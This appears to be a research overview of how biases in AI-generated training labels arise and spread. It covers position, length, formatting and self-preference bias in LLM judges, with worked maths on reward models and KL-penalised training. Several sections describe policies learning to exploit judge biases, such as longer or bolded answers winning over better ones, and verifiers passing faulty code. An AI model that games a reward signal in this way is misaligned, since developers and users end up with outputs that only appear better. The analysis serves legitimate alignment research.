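# Bias in AI-generated training feedback: how it enters, how it spreads and how to monitor it

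## What is AI-generated feedback, and what counts as bias in it?

AI-generated feedback (AI feedback) is any label, score or comparison that a model produces and a developer uses to train a model. People used to do this work. A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue a prompt plausibly without answering it well. Developers therefore add a later stage of training, in which a person or a model judges the responses and training shifts the model towards those that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the judging, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model does. The judging model is called the AI annotator or, in many papers, an LLM judge.

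### From two responses to a trained policy

The process usually starts with two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of several language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater picks GPT-4's answer, and that choice is a preference label, a record of which response somebody judged better. GPT-4's answer is more up to date, but it is also longer and more cautious, and we can't tell from a single label which of these qualities led the rater to prefer it.

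From many such labels the developer fits a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula. For a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a score r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. According to Liu and colleagues, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights until the formula makes the observed labels as probable as possible.

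Next comes the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a source of responses: π(y | x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raises the probability of the high scorers. With no brake, training would carry the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training maximises

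average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy and β the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) a factor that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two responses that the starting policy gives equally often, one point apart in score. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring one about 7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1 it does so about 22,000 times as often.

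Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy without a reward model. Solving the last equation for the score gives β · log(π / π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This prompt term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both responses share it. The formula then gives the probability of each label as a function of the policy, so developers can train the policy directly on the labels, much as they would train a classifier. However, they have no separate scoring model to test before the labels affect the policy.

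For mathematics and code, developers often train models without preferences. A verifier marks each response correct or incorrect, and training rewards those marked correct. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of verifier. One is a program, such as a compiler, a proof checker or a set of unit tests, and training with it is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The other is a trained model, whose mark only approximates correctness. Both kinds can reward a bad response (a false positive) or withhold the reward from a good one (a false negative). For example, unit tests with gaps can pass faulty code.

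### Where a model takes the human's place

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the first pipeline of this kind in 2022, under the name Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called the constitution. In the first phase, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against the principles and rewrites it, often several times. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewrites, which replace the human-written demonstrations used in RLHF. In the second phase, the model generates pairs of responses, and a feedback model labels each pair following an instruction such as "choose the less harmful response". This replaced only part of the human work, because the reward model learned harmlessness from AI labels but helpfulness from human ones, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) recounts.

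In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human labels. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports that human evaluators showed no statistically significant preference between the outputs of RLAIF-trained and RLHF-trained models on summarisation and helpful dialogue. That result is an average over two kinds of task, so it could hide faults that evaluators do not notice or that offset one another. The same overview reports that later researchers returned to mixing human and AI feedback after finding that RLAIF alone made models more harmless but sometimes less correct.

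Developers have since used AI at every step that once needed a person. A general-purpose model, a narrow classifier for toxicity or factual error, or a group of such models can label pairs or assign scores. A trained verifier can mark solutions that no program can check. Some pipelines label responses without reading them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* covers work by Kim and colleagues (2023), who built synthetic comparisons in which the response labeled better is the one from the larger model, or from the model that had more worked examples in its prompt.

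### How much of today's feedback comes from models?

How far AI feedback has replaced human feedback is hard to establish from outside the laboratories, and the published evidence is mixed. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, describe modern pipelines as increasingly replacing human labels with model judgments. Srivastava and Aggarwal still call RLHF the dominant method for alignment. Neither work gives a count. A WIRED investigation from September 2025, relayed by Slashdot, found internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, was using its human raters to train a system that would rate responses automatically and eventually replace the raters. But the human workforce is still large. Futurism reports that Mercor, which supplies raters, hired tens of thousands of contractors in a single year after it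 signed partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. All of this evidence is academic commentary or press reporting, not laboratories' figures for their own models.

Even a laboratory's own figure might be wrong, because contractors use AI too. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. The rules forbid contractors to use AI. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using it anyway, and one said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and showed what they presented as their termination letter. Mercor told Cox that it removes any expert it confirms has used AI on a task. International Business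 Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in Cox's article.

Nobody knows how many cases go unnoticed. Reviewers are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which the internal guidance calls unreliable, so they look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Those signs can reveal that a written critique came from AI, but a preference label has no wording to check. A contractor who pastes two responses into a chatbot and copies its verdict leaves little trace except speed, and can hide that by waiting a few minutes. A dataset that a developer has bought and recorded as human feedback can therefore contain an unknown share of AI labels, conceivably even a majority. The interviews prove that the practice exists, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how common it is.

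### Noise, bias and disagreement

Whether AI-generated labels do harm depends on how they differ from the labels they replace. Xia and colleagues define bias as any gap between two probabilities: g, the probability that a human evaluator prefers response y₁ to y₂ for a given prompt, and g̃ ("g-tilde"), the probability that the AI annotator labels y₁ as the better one.

Srivastava and Aggarwal work with scores instead. Write R*(x) for the true quality of a response, with x now standing for the prompt and response together. Then

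R_human(x) = R*(x) + ε and R_AI(x) = R*(x) + δ(x)

Here ε is a random error that averages to zero, so averaging a hundred independent ratings reduces its typical size to one tenth of that in a single rating. The term δ(x) is a fixed function of the text, so it is the same in every rating of a given response and averaging doesn't reduce it. A real AI annotator has both kinds of error, and its δ might be a bonus for length or for a confident tone.

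Putting the AI score into the Bradley–Terry formula connects the two definitions:

g̃ = σ( [R*(y₁) − R*(y₂)] + [δ(y₁) − δ(y₂)] )

If δ is the same for both responses, it cancels, so an annotator that overrates everything by two points still produces sound preference labels. Its pass marks would not be sound if it served as a verifier. The part of δ that varies with some feature of the response is harmful, because a policy can learn to produce more of that feature.

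The definition from Xia and colleagues is wider than this, because random mistakes also open a gap between g̃ and g. Suppose 90% of people prefer y₁, and an annotator shares that preference but flips one label in five at random. Then g̃ is 0.74, and y₁'s Bradley–Terry lead shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.0, but y₁ still wins. Now suppose 60% of people prefer y₁, a lead of 0.4 points, and the annotator adds one point to y₂ because it is longer. The lead becomes −0.6, g̃ falls to 0.35, and the worse response wins. The first error is random noise, which does not depend on the content of a response once its true quality is given. The second is systematic error, or bias, which depends on some feature of the prompt or the response.

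*ABC-Align* (2026) builds the distinction into a simulation. Each response is a list of 20 numbers, and its true quality is a weighted sum of them. The human labels contain random noise. The biased annotator has no added noise, but its weights differ from the true ones by a tilt of size μ in a random direction. A tilt of μ = 1 works out to an angle of about 13 degrees between the tilted and true weights, so the two rankings disagree on roughly 7% of pairs. This annotator would pass any consistency test because it gives the same answer every time it sees the same pair.

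The overview *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". This is a fair rule of thumb, but human errors do not always average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions can all err in the same direction.

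Disagreement among people is a separate matter and need not involve any error. If g is 0.6, perhaps six people in ten prefer the fuller answer and four prefer the shorter one, and each is right about their own preference. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula assumes a single preference mechanism for all annotators, and that developers have to decide whether to estimate everyone's average preference, a subgroup's, or each person's own. Until they decide, neither g nor the bias has a definite value. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the example of an older annotator estimating how Gen Z would judge the slang word "slay". The annotator may have the wrong people in mind, or may think of the right people and still project their own norms onto the word. The paper treats these as two distinct biases, in addition to random noise, and applies the same split to human and AI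 annotators.

Disagreement among people also limits how often any annotator can match human labels. Where 60% of people prefer y₁, no annotator can match a randomly chosen person's label more than 60% of the time, and two randomly chosen people match each other only 52% of the time. An AI annotator that always picks y₁ therefore matches human labels more often than a second person would. It also turns a 60–40 split into 100–0, which removes the minority's preference from the training data.

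### Why the same agreement can hide different biases

Researchers often check an AI annotator by measuring its agreement with people, the share of pairs on which its label matches the human one. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) measures the labelling accuracy of LLaMA-3.3-70B this way, with 50% as the score for random guessing. Agreement measures how many mistakes the annotator makes, but not which pairs they occur on. In the made-up example below, each pair has a longer and a shorter response, and each entry gives the one the annotator chose.

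| Pair | Human label | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | longer | longer | longer |
| 2 | longer | longer | longer |
| 3 | longer | shorter (error) | longer |
| 4 | longer | longer | longer |
| 5 | longer | longer | longer |
| 6 | shorter | shorter | longer (error) |
| 7 | shorter | longer (error) | shorter |
| 8 | shorter | shorter | shorter |
| 9 | shorter | shorter | longer (error) |
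| 10 | shorter | shorter | shorter |

Both annotators agree with people on eight of the ten pairs. Annotator A makes one error in each direction, so it chooses the longer response five times, as often as people do. Annotator B chooses the longer response in both of its errors, so it chooses the longer response seven times in total. A agrees with people on four of the five pairs where they chose the longer response and on four of the five where they chose the shorter. B agrees with them on all five pairs in the first group but only three in the second.

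Ten pairs are far too few to rule out chance. But if the pattern held over thousands of pairs, a reward model whose only input was length would learn from B's labels to score the longer response 0.85 points higher (the natural logarithm of 7/3). From A's labels or the human labels, it would learn to score the two responses equally.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, ran a larger version of this comparison in a setting unrelated to training. They simulated 10,000 patients, half of whom received a new drug, and set the drug's true effect on the log-odds of a side effect at 1.0. Three artificial annotators then labelled which patients had the side effect. The first was 85% accurate and made its errors at random, and its labels gave an estimated effect of 0.62. The second was 93.6% accurate but tended to miss side effects among treated patients, which lowered the estimate to 0.37.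 The third was 93.8% accurate but missed side effects mostly among untreated patients, which raised the estimate to 1.43. The least accurate annotator therefore gave the estimate closest to the true effect, although its random errors still pulled the estimate towards zero.

These error patterns were designed to illustrate the point, but real models behave similarly. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found no significant correlation between a model's F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, and the size of its bias. Yang and Wang also had eight language models regrade pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. With human grades, the programme's effect on social studies writing was 0.44. The grades from gpt-oss-120B correlated most strongly with the human grades (0.73) but gave a rather small estimate of the effect. Gemma-3-27B's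 grades had a correlation of 0.65 but gave the estimate closest to the human result, 0.35.

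## Which biases do AI annotators show, and how large are they?

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies twelve potential biases in AI annotators and measures each by altering responses according to set principles and recording how the verdicts change. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also tests twelve, including length, order, appeals to authority, assertive wording, sentiment, gender and race. Because predefined lists include only biases that someone has already thought of, *BiasScope* (2026) uses a language model to search for new ones automatically.

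Most of these biases fall into three groups, depending on what the annotator reacts to: how a response looks (presentation), who wrote or supposedly wrote it (origin), and what it says or whom it concerns (content).

### Presentation: order, length, lists and tone

Many annotators choose a response partly because of its place in the prompt. Researchers check this by showing the same pair twice, in opposite orders, and counting how often the verdict reverses. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Who Judges Matters* on judges from four families of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download): Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The verdict reversed on 55.4% of pairs overall and on 78.8% for Gemma. The judges picked the first response 78% of the time.

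Indecision alone can't produce conflict rates that high. If a judge picks response y₁ with probability p in either order, and its two verdicts are independent, they conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. A higher rate means the order of the responses affects some verdicts. It is less clear why models favour a position, but position probably matters most when the judge finds little else to separate the two responses.

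Some newer models are much more consistent when the order of the responses is swapped. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on pairs of roughly equal quality, again in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same winner both times on about 84% of pairs and Gemma-3-27B on 83%, compared with 16% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Two large reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, scored only 21% (DeepSeek-R1-0528) and 22% (Kimi-K2-Thinking), perhaps because the prompt required a single-letter answer. These percentages are double the shares reported in the paper, which counted only the pairs where a judge chose one designated response both times.

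Order bias does less damage in training than these rates suggest if the developer shuffles the order of the responses. A policy can't learn to have its response shown first, so the bias only adds random noise to the labels. The error becomes systematic when one source always comes first, for example when a script lists the new model's response before the old one's.

Length and structure are different because a policy can learn to produce them. AI annotators probably favour them because longer, better organised answers are often better. Models can learn these cues from ordinary text and human preference labels, then apply them where they no longer indicate quality.

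A judge's preference for lists is a bias only if people don't share it. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint by researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University, therefore starts from human verdicts. Its method, HUB-J, searches pairs on which a judge disagreed with people for features that explain the disagreement. It then takes pairs on which they agreed, modifies the input to change one of these features, and measures how the judge's decisions shift.

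EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports on a study of 1,830 unanimous mismatches between human and model judgments in five public preference datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the verdict in 28.6% of cases on average. A focus on implementation did so in 19.6%, a professional tone in 15.4%, technical jargon in 8.3% and a narrative structure in 7.9%. (The article's subheading wrongly gives 28.6% as the mean of all five features, which is 16%.) List rewrites reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's verdicts, more than for the average judge. In a separate set of held-out cases, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

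These rates probably overstate the bias. A list can be easier to read than the paragraph it replaces, so the new verdict may sometimes be right. An annotator with only a slight preference between two answers will also reverse some verdicts after any rewording. But the effect of rewording alone can't easily explain the gap between lists and narrative structure, since both require a rewrite. EconoTimes reports the researchers' warning that models trained against such evaluators may learn to write longer, more formal and more heavily structured answers.

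*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares an AI judge with people on pairs of unedited stories, one of which came from a reasoning model. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, while the judge preferred it in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%). In Bradley–Terry scores, the reasoning model led by 0.2 points with people and by about 4.1 with the judge, though 60 pairs are too few to estimate the larger lead precisely. Surface style explains part of the gap. The judge had agreed strongly with people in its original setting, but that agreement did not carry over to the next generation of outputs.

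### Origin: why self-preference is hard to measure

Self-preference is an annotator's tendency to favour its own output more than its quality warrants. The main difficulty in measuring it is separating bias from real differences in quality. A judge that picks its own answer in 70% of pairs may be biased, or it may have written the better answer that often.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use the Bradley–Terry formula to model the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is now the true quality gap and b is the bonus the judge gives its own text. The verdicts determine only the sum of δ and b, so a 70% win rate could come from a quality gap of 0.85 points with no bias or from equal quality with a bias of 0.85 points.

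With real judges too, apparent self-preference can depend on whose verdicts are used for comparison. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and it gave its own a win rate of 52.3%. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, which suggests a small self-preference on Qwen's part. But the combined verdicts of three other models put Qwen's win rate at 54.5%, and by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own work.

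### Four ways to separate quality from bias

Chen and colleagues measure a judge's bias toward its own answers with the DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and a gold judge), which is the win rate the judge gives those answers minus the win rate a gold standard gives them. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 together provide the gold standard. In a check on 100 pairs, one model's win rate was 66% under the gold standard and 63% under human annotators, though the two agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. Llama-3.1-70B had a DBG score of 0.4 points when paired with a smaller model, while Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, scored 41.7.

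The subtraction has two weaknesses. If the gold judges share a preference with the judge under test, the subtraction removes that preference from the score. An unbiased judge can also get a high score because it judges poorly. Suppose a small model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, but the model can't judge at all and guesses. It then picks its own answer in half of the pairs, which gives it a DBG score of 42 points without any self-preference. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Roytburg and colleagues attributed almost 90% of observed self-preference to judges' limited ability to assess quality.

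Yang and colleagues instead look for pairs in which δ is close to zero. Their twenty models each answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set of everyday requests. Two further models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, marked every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers count as equal if their average marks differ by no more than 0.25. The marking cost $77.81, against an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. Each of the twenty then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. The measure of self-preference is

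β = ρ − ρ_null

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, and ρ_null is the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest β. It chose its own answer twice in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.229. It chose its own answer twice in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured others' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

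The method identifies equal answers only roughly. The two marking models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap the method allows between two equal answers. Averaging their marks helps, and human judgments on deliberately difficult cases matched the automatic sorting for 79.8% of pairs.

The baseline is a bigger problem because it can't fully remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Each pair enters the baseline with either answer as the designated one, so a preference for length raises the figure when the longer answer is designated and lowers it when the shorter one is. A judge that always picks the longer answer and always writes the longest one itself would have a ρ of 1 and a ρ_null of 0.5, which gives a β of 0.5, even though it would favour an equally long answer from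 another model just as much.

Awuni and colleagues test whether a judge favours other models from its own family, so no judge scores its own output. Judges from each of the four families compared all six pairings of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts.

To test whether the Qwen judge favors Qwen's answers, the researchers compare its support for those answers with the support that the other three judges give the same answers. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers with its support for other families' answers would again mix bias with quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel. In the table, support is the average share of a comparison that a judge awards to a family's answer, with a reversed verdict counted as half.

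| Answers from | Support from same-family judge | Average support from other judges | Bias, comparing judges | Apparent bias, comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Qwen and Yi both favour answers from their own model family by 7.6 percentage points when different judges are compared on the same answers. Comparing each judge's ratings of different answers instead makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral. The average bias across the four families, measured by comparing judges, is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval's public ranking. Controlling for the verdicts of two human annotators did not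 reduce the effect, but they often disagreed, so they could have missed small differences in quality. Developers whose annotator and policy come from the same family therefore have reason to worry. A related form of contamination, preference leakage, arises when the annotator is related to the model that generated the training data.

Familiar wording may explain much of this. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The judges gave tokens in same-family answers about twice the probability that they gave tokens in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this familiarity to their statistical model, the same-family effect shrank by 61%, though they don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect. Chen and colleagues changed the wording itself by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers of each pair in a common style. The DBG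 score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4.

If self-preference depends on wording, it should disappear when models judge outputs that contain none of their own wording. Chae and colleagues tested this with ten models. Each model chose 20 items from a pool of 200 ready-made, one-sentence story constraints, which describe an event, a character, a setting or a style, and repeated this thirty times. The selections still differed enough between models that a simple classifier correctly identified the source of 50.7% of them, against 10% by chance. All ten models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made each one.

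Chae and colleagues found that self-preference averaged 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) after they controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores. With those two judges included, the average was 0.181, another case of weak judging that looks like bias. Before these adjustments, several models appeared to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, and GPT-5.5 did so by 0.86, but nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores.

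### Stated authorship

The same team then told the judges who had supposedly made each selection. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that had received nearly equal scores in the blind round. Each selection was presented both as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", so the labels were often false.

Under the self-label, judges gave their own selections an average of 4.92 points and those of other models 4.91. Under the other-label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. The label therefore changed the average score by about 0.4 points, while the true source changed it by at most 0.02. All ten judges scored selections higher under the self-label than under the other-label. Compared with the blind scores, the self-label raised ratings and the other-label lowered them, though not every judge showed both effects.

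Company names may have a similar effect. The techtrenches.dev blog post *The Bias Lives in the Weights* describes a September 2025 paper in which GPT-4o and Gemini rated options connected with their own company above equivalent alternatives. When the researchers assigned a model a competitor's identity, it favored options connected with that competitor instead.

A developer can keep labels of this kind out of training data by leaving out who wrote each response. A pipeline such as Constitutional AI is a less clear case, because the model criticises an answer that may appear in the conversation as its own, which could work like a self-label. Chae and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

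### Where the four measurements conflict

The studies appear to disagree about whether self-preference exists. Awuni and colleagues found it in all four model families, Yang and colleagues found it in fewer than half of their models, and Chae and colleagues found none in the blind condition.

Averaging explains part of the disagreement. The twenty values of β from Yang and colleagues average only 0.017 because strong positive and negative leanings offset each other. Chae and colleagues also found an average near zero, with wide variation between judges. Both sets of results suggest that self-preference is small on average, although some models strongly favor their own outputs and others strongly disfavor them. A developer who relies on a single annotator gets that annotator's leaning, even if the average across models is near zero.

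The choice of material explains more. Awuni and colleagues used ordinary answers, where familiar wording could have an effect, while Chae and colleagues removed that wording. Their findings are compatible if blind self-preference is mostly a preference for familiar prose. Training usually involves ordinary prose, so the near-zero result from Chae and colleagues is better evidence about the mechanism than about the amount of bias in actual labels. Any policy that learns to write in the preferred style can exploit such a preference, even if it comes from an unrelated model family.

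The results for individual models are harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues also tested Claude-3.5-Haiku, which reversed its verdict on 46% of pairs when the order changed. On the remaining pairs it chose its own answer 96.6% of the time, against 88.0% for the gold standard, which suggests self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a year newer, leans further towards other models' answers than any other model tested by Yang and colleagues. The difference could come from the models or the methods, and nobody has tested both models with both methods.

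The three model families that appear in both Yang's and Awuni's studies have the same order of self-preference, with Gemma highest, followed by Qwen and then Llama. This agreement is weak support, since three families would fall into the same order by chance one time in six, and the two studies used different generations of each.

### Content: values, politics and people

There is much less evidence on content biases than on biases about presentation or origin. An annotator's values come from its training data and instructions, and a contested question may have no agreed answer to compare its judgments with.

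TwinViews, a 2024 test of political bias summarised on techtrenches.dev, consists of 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Reward models trained on datasets of true and false statements scored the left-leaning statements higher, even after the researchers removed explicitly political and factually loaded material. The researchers did not claim that training for truthfulness caused this skew. The blog gives no figure for its size, and the reward models are now at least two years old.

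*UDHRBench* (2026) uses human labels to test how well AI judges recognise responses that conflict with human rights. Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-focused model Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about fourteen to one with one prompt and twenty to one with another. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one.

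A developer who used Fanar as a verifier would therefore reward some bad responses, while one who used ChatGPT would fail to reward some good ones. Fanar's safety filter also blocked it from judging a disproportionate share of the responses with violations, so a training set built from its judgments would be missing some of the labels that matter most.

Annotators can also react to the people a text describes. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2026) had language models choose between two candidates for promotions, loans and university places. He then swapped the candidates' gender labels and left the rest of each profile unchanged. Most models chose women slightly more often, but they chose men and women almost equally in decisions such as layoffs and evictions. Ethnicity had an extremely small effect on favourable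 decisions, which was detectable only when Rozado pooled the models and disappeared when he removed the explicit ethnicity field. The order of the candidates markedly affected the choices.

None of this was training feedback, but a choice between two people has the same form as a choice between two responses. Rozado also describes an earlier study in which models favoured résumés with female names when they compared two résumés directly, but treated male and female names more equally when they assessed each résumé alone. This may be because a bias too small to change a score can still decide a close comparison. If so, slight biases would affect preference labels more than separate scores.

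### Are stronger models less biased?

Progress on order bias looks real. Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, while the figures for Gemma-3-27B imply reversals on at most 17%. Gemma-3-27B was also tested on pairs of nearly equal quality, which should make reversals more likely. But DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi-K2-Thinking did poorly, so size and reasoning ability don't guarantee such an improvement.

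Capable judges still show other presentation biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* finds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Reward-V2, a specialised reward model, are both highly susceptible to several of the twelve biases it examines.

Findings conflict on whether larger or more capable models show less self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that self-preference falls with size. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the DBG score, a measure of self-preference, drops from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion. Yang and colleagues report that more capable models are often no less biased, and sometimes more so.

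Much of this conflict may come from how the two measures treat weak judges. A judge that guesses looks strongly biased on the DBG score whenever its own answers are poor, as the 8% example showed. The measure β can instead make a weak judge look neutral. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has a β of about zero because it chose its own answer twice in 0.7% of pairs and a designated answer twice in 0.7%. It almost never chose the same answer twice because its choices depended so heavily on the order of the answers.

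Among judges that can tell good answers from bad, the evidence shows no clear trend in self-preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both give steady verdicts when the order of the answers changes, but they are at opposite ends of the self-preference scale. Reasoning models show no consistent pattern either. Chen and colleagues compared three models with the same 32-billion-parameter base and found self-preference (DBG) scores of 2.6 for the ordinary model and 4.8 and 0.6 for the two reasoning versions.

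Changing the judging procedure partly reduces bias. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. *Auditing the Judge* uses a regression to estimate the effect of each presentation feature and subtracts it from the judge's verdict. According to EconoTimes, this corrected about 31.8% of the bias-driven shifts.

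Most of these measurements are of models that are no longer current. GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Haiku, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2, Yi 1.5 and the three models used for the DBG gold standard all date from 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newest of the twenty models in Yang's study date from 2025. Chae and colleagues tested mostly 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but on sets of story constraints rather than the kind of answers that annotators label for training.

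## How does a bias in the labels become behaviour in the trained model?

A slight preference in the labels can become something the trained model does almost every time, because the optimal policy's probabilities depend exponentially on the reward. When the reward model gives a bonus for some feature of the text, training multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(bonus / β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

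### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Suppose an annotator compares pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, and picks the long one 60% of the time. To fit these labels, the reward model must score long answers higher by

b = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41 points

If the starting policy writes long answers with probability p, their odds under the optimal policy are

p / (1 − p) · exp(b / β) = p / (1 − p) · 1.5^(1/β)

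The table turns these odds back into shares of long answers.

| Long answers before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

At β = 1, a policy that starts out giving the long answer 50% of the time ends up giving it 60% of the time, which is how often the annotator picks it. At smaller values of β, the policy ends above 60%, even though the annotator's rate is the same.

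Real preferences can be much stronger than 60%. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 pairs of responses that differed only in whether they contained bold text. The model preferred the bold version in 89.5% of pairs, with ties counted as half. A reward model that learned from such pairs alone would give bold text a bonus of 2.1 points, enough to raise a policy's share of responses with bold text from 50% to 99% even at β = 0.5.

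When the bonus for length outweighs the difference in quality, training makes the model more likely to give the worse answer. If the long answer is worse by 0.3 points, it still scores 0.1 higher with the bonus, and at β = 0.1 a policy that initially produced it 50% of the time will produce it 74% of the time after training.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this because the penalty for favouring a response depends on how rare that response was at the start. If half of a policy's answers are long at first and training makes all of them long, the penalty is at most β · ln 2, or 0.07 points at β = 0.1, while the average reward rises by 0.2 points. An excellent answer that the starting policy gives once in a thousand attempts needs a reward lead of 0.69 points just to make up half of the responses. Training therefore picks up common, superficial features more easily than rare good answers.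 Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about formatting, which is usually easier to manipulate than the quality of a response.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the reward model fits the annotator's probabilities perfectly and that the policy is fully optimised. In practice, developers train on a limited number of labels and stop before the optimum, so the shift may be smaller than the table shows. It can also be larger if the reward model overrates kinds of long answers that the annotator never saw.

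The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling both leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so β = 0.1 can constrain the policy more in one pipeline than in another. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns on some of them can affect its behaviour on the rest.

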